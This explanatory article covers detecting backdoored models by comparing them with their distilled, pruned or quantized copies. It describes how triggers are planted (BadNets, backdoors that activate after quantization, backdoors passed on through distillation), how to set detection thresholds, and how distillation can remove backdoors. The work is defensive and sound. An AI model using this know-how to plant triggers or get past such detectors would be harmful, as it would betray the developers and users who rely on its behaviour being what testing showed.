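# Disagreement between a model and its distilled or compressed copy as a signal of backdoors and anomalous inputs

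## What it means for a model and its copy to disagree

A neural network that performs well is often too large or too slow for the people who want to run it, so they make a smaller or faster copy. They may train a smaller network to imitate the original (knowledge distillation), remove some of the original's weights (pruning), or store the weights in fewer bits (quantization). A good copy gives nearly the same outputs as the original on ordinary inputs. When the outputs differ, the input may contain a backdoor trigger or be unlike anything in the training data. It may also bring out a trait that the developer did not know the model had.

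The *suspect model* is the model being checked. The *comparison model* is its distilled, fine-tuned, pruned or quantized version, whose outputs the checker compares with the suspect model's. Research papers more often call the two models teacher and student, where the student learns to imitate the teacher, but either can be the suspect model, depending on the paper. Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, distil a clean student from a backdoored teacher. In other defences, the teacher is a copy fine-tuned on clean data and the student is the backdoored network.

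### What the models output

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes one number for each class it knows. These numbers are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Take a road-sign classifier with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. If a photograph produces the logits 4.55, 1.39 and 0, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the predicted label is "stop". A second model could give the same label with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so a check that looks only at labels misses some differences.

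At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where tokens are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens so far, as *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) sets out. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Small differences between two models can grow over a response, because once the models choose different tokens, they continue from different texts.

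### How developers make the copy

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. One handwritten 2 may have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. Numbers this small have almost no effect on training, so they divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

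qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 3 the road-sign output above softens to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, the same figures that *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) uses to illustrate the effect. The student then minimizes a weighted sum of two cross-entropies (cross-entropy, H, is a standard penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities):

loss = (1 − λ) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + λ · H(true label, student at 1)

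Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small λ, which puts little weight on the true labels. The softened term is multiplied by T² because its gradients shrink as 1/T². On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the softened outputs of a large network, which made 67.

For language models, the distillation loss usually compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at each position. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over all positions. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical mixture of cross-entropy on the response tokens and a KL term, with a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 2. The alternative is sequence-level distillation,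 which *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes as transferring the whole generated output. The student trains on text the teacher has written, which is possible even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole neurons. A common rule is to drop the weights with the smallest absolute values. Suppose a neuron computes 0.9a − 0.02b + 0.4c from three inputs and the developer drops the weight on b. When all three inputs equal 1, the output changes only from 1.28 to 1.30. When b is 30 and the others are still 1, the output changes from 0.70 to 1.30. If b is large only on rare inputs, a test on ordinary data will not reveal the larger change.

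Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s, so the stored value is s · round(w/s). Four bits allow 16 values. With a step of 0.1, these could run from −0.8 to 0.7, and the weights 0.34, −0.57 and 0.04 would become 0.3, −0.6 and 0. No weight inside the range moves by more than 0.05, but almost all move, and the errors can add up. The sum of these three weights goes from −0.19 to −0.30. The predicted label changes most easily on inputs where the original model's top two classes were nearly tied.

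### Backdoors and unfamiliar inputs

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. In the classic form described by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigns any image with the patch to that class. For example, a road-sign classifier could label any sign with the patch as a speed limit sign.

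Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor that affects only stop signs. When the stop signs were marked with a yellow square, the network classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean photographs would have little reason to reject it. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

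Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, but papers differ on which inputs to count. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, divides by all triggered inputs. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "speed limit" and 300 of 1,000 triggered signs are speed limits, a perfect classifier with no backdoor scores 30% on the first definition and zero on the second.

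A triggered input is easy to confuse with an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data the model trained on. The two main kinds of out-of-distribution input come from covariate shift and semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. For example, a stop sign photographed in snow is still a stop sign. Under semantic shift, a new class appears, such as a type of sign the classifier has never seen. The model should then make no prediction, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, because none of its labels is right.

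A stop sign with a yellow square may look odd to a person, but the backdoored model was trained on such signs and learned to assign them to the target class. A clean comparison model should still predict the ordinary class, so we know which way the two should disagree. On a truly unfamiliar input, neither model has learned what to do. They may disagree because nothing in training forced them to extrapolate in the same way, and there is no particular label to expect from either.

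Some triggers look ordinary. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in a training set, and adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball has a similar effect without any tampering, because the classifier had learned a shortcut from ordinary data. They argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a trigger in a simple grid game. It was a cross of five lava squares, which random placement of the lava could produce but rarely would. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might well miss such triggers. A comparison model might also respond to them in the same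 way if enough of its own training data contains the same feature.

### Why a lost behaviour shows up as disagreement

Gu and colleagues define a backdoor as successful if, on every triggered input, the backdoored network gives a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give. A user who had the honestly trained network could look for triggered inputs by running both networks and comparing their labels. The user does not have it, and therefore tries to make a substitute by distilling or compressing the suspect model.

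Whether disagreement is a useful signal depends on which of the model's behaviours the copying process brings out. Yoshida and Fujino distil with clean, unlabelled data, which does not activate the backdoor, so the student learns to imitate only the teacher's normal behaviour. Pruning and quantization may involve no imitation, but the developer checks that the copy is still accurate on ordinary inputs before accepting it. Behaviour that ordinary inputs never bring out can change without affecting that check.

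Pruning could also affect a backdoor by removing neurons that fire only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues found groups of such neurons in their road-sign networks, and a developer who removes neurons that are idle on clean data could remove them. Quantization is less selective, since rounding changes the weights behind both ordinary behaviour and the backdoor.

However, a copy can learn behaviour that its training inputs never exercised. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data they used to train a student on handwritten digits. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected its bias against that class. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits evidently contained a lot of information about 3s. They probably contain much less about a trigger patch that resembles nothing in the ordinary data, though this is a guess and may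 depend on the particular trigger and teacher. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that deliberately uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small teacher to a larger student.

There are therefore four cases, depending on which of the two models has the flaw.

| | Comparison model lacks the flaw | Comparison model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect model has the flaw** | Outputs differ on triggered inputs | Outputs match, and the check misses the flaw |
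| **Suspect model lacks the flaw** | Outputs match, and there is nothing to find | Outputs differ, but the flaw is in the copy |

A model and its copy can disagree on a triggered input because of a backdoor only when one of them has the backdoor and the other doesn't. If both have it, both return the planted output, and if neither has it, both return the ordinary output. Even when only one has it, the outputs match if the planted output is the same as the ordinary one, as when the trigger patch is placed on a traffic sign that already belongs to the target class. Agreement is therefore possible both when the suspect model is clean and when the copy has fully inherited its backdoor.

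The case at the bottom right can happen in practice. If the distillation data contains poisoned examples, the comparison model can learn a backdoor directly from them, as did some of the students that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher. An attacker can also design a model whose backdoor is inactive at full precision and becomes active after quantization. A difference in outputs therefore doesn't show which model is at fault.

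Real models fit the table only roughly. A copy can inherit part of a backdoor. For instance, it may respond to the trigger in fewer positions than the original, so the two disagree on some triggered inputs and agree on others. Copies also disagree with their originals for harmless reasons, such as having less capacity. A usable test therefore needs a measure of disagreement and a threshold for how much to tolerate.

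### Screening, sorting and auditing

The comparison has three uses, and they differ mainly in who supplies the trigger.

The most direct way to use disagreement is to screen inputs while the model is in service. The system runs both models on each input, and if they disagree, it holds the input back or sends it to a person. Nobody has to search for the trigger, because an attacker must present it to use the backdoor. The same set-up can catch out-of-distribution inputs as they arrive. However, the second model must run all the time, and the system must decide quickly. Abad and colleagues note that execution time often limits online defences of this kind.

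A second use is to check a training set for poisoned examples. Any triggers are already in the data, and the check doesn't have to be fast. In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), Yoshida and Fujino distil a comparison model from the backdoored one using clean data, then classify the training set with both models and use the differences to pick out the poisoned examples. The clean data has to come from another source. Abad and colleagues call access to a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the literature, but someone who doubts their whole data supply may not have one.

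Auditing a model before release is harder because the auditor does not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues concentrated on roughly this situation, since many organizations take models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training data. They stress that trojans stay dormant during normal testing. Comparing a suspect model with its copy on a clean test set has the same weakness, because without the trigger even a model in the top left of the table gives its ordinary outputs. The auditor has to guess likely triggers or search for inputs that make the two models disagree. For text the search space is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and each could go in many places in a prompt.

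## How to measure disagreement and decide how much is too much

To use disagreement as a test, the checker needs a score that rises as the two models differ more, and a threshold above which an input counts as suspicious. The choice of score depends on how much of each model the checker can see, because some suppliers return only a predicted label while others provide the weights.

### Four measures of disagreement

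The simplest measure is whether the top label differs between the two models, which requires only a label from each. The share of inputs on which the labels differ is the disagreement rate, or churn.

A finer measure is one minus the probability that the comparison model gives to the suspect model's label. If the suspect model predicts "stop" and the comparison model gives "stop" a probability of 0.60, the score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The suspect model can be a black box that returns only labels. The comparison model must return probabilities, which is rarely a problem because the checker usually made it.

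If both models return probabilities, the checker can compare the whole distributions with the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p is the suspect model's output and q is the comparison model's. Suppose the road-sign classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for stop, speed limit and warning, and its copy gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both predict "stop", but the divergence is

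0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.365 − 0.090 − 0.035 = 0.24 nats

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model and its copy depends on the direction of the comparison, and a change to the copy can raise it in one direction while lowering it in the other. *TempQuant* (2026) considers a quantized language model whose top token differs from the original's. Making the copy more confident raises the divergence from original to copy, because the original's preferred token loses probability. It lowers the divergence from copy to original, because the copy puts less probability on tokens that the original rules out. A threshold set for one direction therefore can't be used for the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions because it measures each distribution against the average of the two. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the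 unit that goes with natural logarithms).

The fourth measure compares the two models' internal features, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces from the input. The score is the squared distance between the two models' lists f and g, Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)². Computing it requires access to the internals of both models, and the lists must correspond position by position, as they do when a student has been trained to match the teacher's features. If the student's layers differ in size from the teacher's, it needs an extra layer that converts features from one size to the other.

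The table compares the 0.24-nat example with a hypothetical sign that contains a trigger. For that sign, the suspect model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "speed limit", while the comparison model assigns 0.97 to "stop" and 0.02 to "speed limit".

| Measure | Access needed | Ordinary sign | Triggered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed top label | Labels from both | No | Yes |
| 1 − comparison model's confidence in the suspect model's label | Suspect model's label, comparison model's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.98 |
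| KL divergence, suspect to comparison | Probabilities from both | 0.24 | 3.83 |
| Squared feature distance | Internals of both | Depends on the features | Depends on the features |

Very small divergences may be numerical error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a language model with two nearly identical 8-bit copies. PyTorch's standard function understated the mean divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It also returned negative values, which are mathematically impossible, for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. When the paper compared two ways of running a single model, the function was off by more than 600% at some precisions, while a calculation from the logits was off by less than 0.05%.

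### Scoring a whole response

With language models, the checker should feed both models the same text, so that they predict each token from the same context, and compare their next-token distributions at each position. The usual summary is the mean KL divergence over positions, but a mean can hide a short burst of disagreement, so it makes sense to record the maximum as well. If one token in a 200-token response has a divergence of 4 and the rest have 0.02, the mean is about 0.04, the same as if every token had a divergence of 0.04.

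The largest differences between a model and its copy are often about wording. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student before distillation. The log-probabilities they gave to the same token differed on average by 1.23 at style-related positions, such as discourse words and formatting, and by 0.35 at mathematical ones. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest divergences between a model and its 3-bit copy at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Flagging the tokens with the most disagreement will therefore mostly pick out words like these. Comparing each position with similar positions in clean text would probably help.

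### How closely copies match on ordinary inputs

Two good classifiers can disagree often. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second gets everything right that the first does, but they can disagree on 19% if their mistakes never overlap. Predicted labels also change when a developer retrains the same network, because the starting weights and the batches of training examples are random. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) describes this even when the retrained models have similar accuracy.

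Much of this noise can remain after distillation, even though the student trains to match the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* using students with the same architecture as their teachers, which could in principle have copied them exactly. They trained the students only on the teachers' outputs, not the true labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after they added synthetic images to the distillation data. On the larger ImageNet dataset, agreement was 85.5%, although the student was slightly more accurate than the teacher (75.3% against 74.8%). On film reviews, agreement was 86.5%. It exceeded 99% only in a much easier case, a small digit classifier with a very large distillation set.

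The main obstacle was optimization. In a simplified experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Starting the student close to the teacher's final weights did help. A student that started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's reached nearly 100% agreement, but one that started 25% of the way got stuck. Giving the student the teacher's *initial* weights made their internal features slightly more alike but left test agreement at 77%, so similar features do not guarantee similar outputs.

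Harmless disagreement should be lower for fine-tuned, pruned and quantized copies than for a student that starts from random weights, because the copies start from the suspect model's own weights, at least if the changes are mild. But a copy that stays close to the original is also more likely to keep its backdoor.

Some of a student's agreement with its teacher has little to do with that teacher. Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from a different, independently trained teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) makes a similar comparison with more than 4,000 models. Its control networks had the teacher's architecture and starting weights but trained on the true labels, with the data in a different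 order. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images and the controls on 15.3%. When the teacher had trained on heavily altered images, the figures were 13.6% for students and 19.6% for controls.

In that second case, the extra agreement was mostly on the teacher's mistakes. Compared with the best control, students agreed with the teacher about 12 percentage points more often on images the teacher got wrong, and the increase was far smaller on images it got right. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found something similar in models that identify particle jets from top quarks. Distillation reduced the KL divergence between teacher and student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. It also pulled students towards the teacher's errors on the top-quark jets about which the teacher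 was least confident. This makes checking harder, because a checker wants the copy to differ from the suspect model exactly where the suspect model is wrong. However, these were errors on ordinary data, and a planted response to a trigger may not transfer in the same way.

Language models show much the same pattern. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In mathematical reasoning, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance and how often it gave the teacher's answer. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, found that even mild quantization, from 16 bits to 8, changed 5.0% of a 0.6-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. A developer who checks only a copy's accuracy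 could easily miss such changes.

### Setting the threshold

If a checker flagged every image that Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet student labeled differently from its teacher, the checker would wrongly flag 14.5% of ordinary images. A checker who compares only labels can't lower this false positive rate without making a new copy, but one who uses a graded score, such as the KL divergence, can choose the rate by setting a threshold.

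*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the standard procedure. The checker scores n clean inputs, chooses a false positive rate α, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 clean inputs and α = 1%, k is 991, so the detector flags any new input that scores above the 991st smallest clean score. A new clean input from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm. For a rate of 0.01%, the checker needs at least 9,999 clean inputs, because with fewer than that k would be larger than n.

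The clean inputs must be ones the comparison model did not train on. With ordinary image augmentation, Stanton and colleagues' larger students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation data but much less well on test images. A threshold set on the distillation data would therefore be too low and raise too many alarms.

The 1% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an unlucky set may produce a persistently higher false-alarm rate, and give a stricter method that controls this risk. By the usual formula, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine in ten calibration sets. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

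A supposedly clean set may contain triggered inputs. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 inputs have the trigger and get the 20 highest scores. The threshold, which is the 991st smallest score, then comes from a triggered input, and the detector will miss roughly half of future triggered inputs. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that hidden outliers usually make the detector miss more outliers without raising more false alarms. Deleting the highest scores without checking them also removes unusual but legitimate inputs, which pushes the false positive rate above its target. Bashari et al. instead recommend inspecting the highest-scoring inputs by hand, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers, though a person may not recognize a subtle trigger.

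The next step is to recheck the threshold on rare but legitimate inputs. An overall false positive rate of 1% could be 0.5% on daytime photographs and 10.5% on night-time ones, if one photograph in 20 is taken at night. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports such a gap in a different kind of detector, which checks an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected it. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard legitimate ones. On domains it had not trained on, its false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. The checker can set a separate threshold for each known group, if there are enough clean examples of each, and should recalibrate when the inputs change.

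Finally, the checker should repeat the comparison with several independently trained copies. If five copies disagree with one another about an input as much as they disagree with the suspect model, the input is probably just hard. If all five output "stop" and the suspect model outputs "speed limit", training noise is a much less likely explanation. The checker should measure on clean data how often all five copies differ from the suspect model. With a 15% disagreement rate, this would happen on only about 0.008% of ordinary inputs if the copies' differences were independent, but the real figure will be higher because hard inputs are hard for every copy. A network retrained from scratch without the teacher's outputs is also a useful control, because it shows how much disagreement to expect between models that only learned the same task.

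Rounding involves no random seed, so repeating the same quantization gives the same copy. Khan and T instead varied the number of bits and the size of the groups of weights that share a scale. To test whether rounding itself carried special information, they also added random noise to the weights with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding, and found no evidence that it did.

### How many alarms are real

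Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. As an illustration, take 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 contain a trigger, and a detector with a 97% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate:

- true alarms: 0.97 × 100 = 97
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total: 10,096

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

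precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of inputs that contain a trigger, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. Cutting F to 0.01% in the example would leave about 100 false alarms and raise the precision to 49%. That is a demanding target. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, and that few reached one in 1,000.

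How much this matters depends on the use. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, 10,096 alarms take 168 hours. If the system asks the user for another photograph, it inconveniences about 1% of users, which may be acceptable. Sorting a training set is easier, partly because poisoned examples may be far more common there. If 1% of a million examples are poisoned, the same detector raises 9,700 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Throwing away 9,900 good examples from a set that large does little harm.

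Research papers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad input above a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and detection rate, and measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate the user could tolerate. It also warns that precision is misleading if the test set contains far more attacks than real use would.

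### Comparing with the suspect model's own uncertainty

Running a second model takes time and memory, so it should provide information that the suspect model's own output does not. The natural baseline is the suspect model's uncertainty, which can be measured from a single run of that model. Common measures are 1 minus the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when every class is equally likely.

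Disagreement between copies does not always beat simpler baselines. Khan and T used disagreement between two quantized copies to predict which of the higher-precision copy's answers were wrong. Their best disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for that copy's own entropy, a difference well within the noise. Running the same copy again with the answer options reordered did better, at 0.732. A fair comparison should therefore include a second run of the suspect model on a slightly altered input, which takes about as much compute as running a copy.

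Disagreement is most likely to add to what the suspect model's own uncertainty shows when the input triggers a backdoor, because a model can be very confident about a planted answer. In the table's examples, the suspect model's entropy is 0.39 on the ordinary sign and 0.06 on the triggered one, so a detector using entropy alone would rank the triggered sign as less suspicious. On unfamiliar inputs, the suspect model may well be uncertain, in which case a second model adds less.

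This suggests looking at uncertainty and disagreement together. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) plots each token's KL divergence against the full-precision model's entropy, which separates disagreement where the original was unsure from disagreement where it was confident. A checker can plot suspicious inputs the same way and prioritize those with low entropy and high divergence. To find out whether the second model is worth running, the checker can fit one detector on uncertainty alone and another on uncertainty plus disagreement, then compare their detection rates on fresh data at the same false positive rate.

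## How to distil a clean copy from a backdoored classifier

A comparison model can expose a trigger only if it keeps the suspect model's ordinary behaviour and loses the backdoor. Distillation often produces such a model, even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. Which images the defender distils on usually matters more than which method they use.

### Distilling on clean, unlabelled images

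In the simplest procedure, which Yoshida and Fujino proposed in 2020, the defender collects images that contain no trigger, runs the suspect model on them, and trains a new network to reproduce its outputs. The defender doesn't have to label the images, because the suspect model's outputs serve as labels. In their experiments, the distilled network performed as well as a model without a backdoor.

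The backdoored road-sign classifier, for example, labels a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign has a yellow square on it. No image in the distillation set has such a square, so training doesn't teach the student to associate the square with speed limits. Given a stop sign with a yellow square, the student will probably ignore the square and output "stop".

But a student can learn about things its training images never showed, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with the digit 3, so the method works only if the suspect model's outputs on clean images carry little information about the backdoor. Wang and Zhao (2025) suppose in *BackWeak* that this is normally true, because a network learns an ordinary backdoor almost separately from its main task.

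Plain distillation also works at ImageNet scale. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) put four ordinary backdoors into ImageNet classifiers and distilled each classifier into a smaller network on clean images. Attack success was 98–100% in the originals and below 1% in the copies. The copies were about as accurate (70.4–71.0%) as one distilled from an original without a backdoor (70.5%). But the originals were about 76% accurate, so each copy must have disagreed with its original on at least 5% of ordinary images.

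### Starting from the suspect model's weights

A student that starts from random weights falls further behind its teacher when it is trained on fewer images. Hong, Zeng and colleagues distilled classifiers on 10,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023). The teachers were 90–94% accurate and the students 69–79%. In one pair, the teacher was right on 92.1% of ordinary images and the student on 74.6%, so the two disagreed on at least 17.5% of them.

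Starting the student from the suspect model's own weights should keep the two models closer. But an exact copy already reproduces the teacher's outputs, so the distillation loss and its gradient are zero, and training leaves the backdoor in place. The defender therefore has to alter the copy first or use a different teacher.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, replace some of the copy's weights with random ones. The share replaced rises from 1% in the first layer to 27% in the last convolutional blocks, and is 10% in the final classification layer. They replace fewer weights in the early layers because those layers detect basic features that are hard to relearn from a few images, and because randomizing later layers does more to break the link between trigger and target class. They then train the copy to match the suspect model's softened probabilities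 on 2,500 unlabelled images.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut average attack success from 97.18% to 3.74%, while accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On GTSRB, a set of German road signs, attack success fell from 97.48% to 0.54%. The pattern of replacement made little difference as long as the early layers kept most of their weights. Replacing about 20% of the weights in every layer reduced attack success to 3.87%, with almost the same accuracy. Replacing more in the early layers than in the later ones cut accuracy to 86.30%.

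The hardest attack for this method on CIFAR-10 was WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. It still succeeded 9.86% of the time. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of distillation images, it succeeded 16.67% of the time, so more clean data is not always better.

### Neural Attention Distillation

The other option is to change the teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, make a teacher out of the suspect model by partly cleaning it:

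1. The defender collects a small set of clean, labelled images. The main experiments use 5% of the training set, or about 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.
2. The defender copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on these images, which weakens the backdoor. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
3. The backdoored network becomes the student. It trains on the same images to predict the true labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.
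4. Training stops after a few epochs (passes through the data), once accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving.

The purified student is the comparison model, so the defender must save an untouched version of the suspect model before step 3.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position. The version that worked best squares the values and adds them up across the C channels:

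A(F) = Σ_c |F_c|²

If two channels have the values 1 and 3 at some position, the map has the value 1 + 9 = 10 there. For each chosen layer, the loss is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after dividing each by its own length:

L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖₂ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖₂ ‖₂

Suppose the teacher's map has values 3, 4, 0 and 0 at four positions, and the student's has 0, 4, 0 and 3. Both maps have Euclidean length 5, so the normalized maps are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), and the loss is √(0.36 + 0.36) ≈ 0.85. Doubling every value in the student's map would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss depends on where the network responds but not on how strongly it responds overall.

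The full objective, averaged over the clean images, is

loss = cross-entropy(true label, student) + β · Σ_l L_NAD(layer l)

where β sets the weight of the attention term. Li and colleagues compare maps at three depths in the network.

Matching maps on clean images may weaken the response to a trigger that never appears in them. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the map adds all channels together, so neurons that serve the backdoor also receive training signal, even when clean images do not activate them. This explanation may hold for backdoor neurons that clean images activate weakly. It can't be quite right for a neuron whose output F is exactly zero on every clean image, because the derivative of F² is 2F, which is also zero.

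The test covered six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. Distillation reduced average attack success from 99.04% to 7.22% and accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.36%, and fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons before fine-tuning, left it at 67.00%. After distillation, attack success ranged from 2.52% for a trigger made of faint stripes to 19.63% for the Trojan attack, which optimizes its trigger against the network.

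Average attack success was 35.93% when the clean data amounted to 1% of the training set, and close to zero at 20%. The results also depend on β. Li and colleagues chose it separately for each attack, so the results somewhat overstate how well the method works. A defender who doesn't know the attack can follow their rule of raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

The teacher can also be trained from scratch instead of derived from the suspect model. Li and colleagues trained such teachers on the 5% of clean data. These teachers were only 61–65% accurate, but they cut the success rate of a simple patch attack from 100% to below 5%. The purified students were 75–79% accurate, compared with 81% when the teacher was fine-tuned. A weak teacher can therefore remove a backdoor, but the resulting comparison model makes more mistakes.

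### Later tests of the 2021 results

Three groups reran Neural Attention Distillation as a baseline for their own methods: Pang and colleagues; Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*; and Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Attention Distillation | Paper's own new method |
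|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mostly CIFAR-10 | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 | – |
| Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.53 | 6.29 | 5.70 | 2.41 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 97.18 | 21.31 | 11.26 | 3.74 |
| Pang and colleagues, GTSRB | 97.48 | 54.87 | 31.83 | 0.54 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 13.19 | 11.97 | 3.30 |
| Huo and Wolter, GTSRB | 77.82 | 35.05 | 25.06 | 3.79 |

In later tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation still removes most backdoors but loses most of its large lead over fine-tuning. The row from Xia and colleagues is the most informative, because they used the same type of network, the same share of clean data and much the same training settings as the original test. On the Trojan attack, fine-tuning left attack success at 3.57% in their test and 71.76% in the original one. The papers do not explain this large gap, which probably comes from details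 of how each group implanted the backdoors and ran the fine-tuning.

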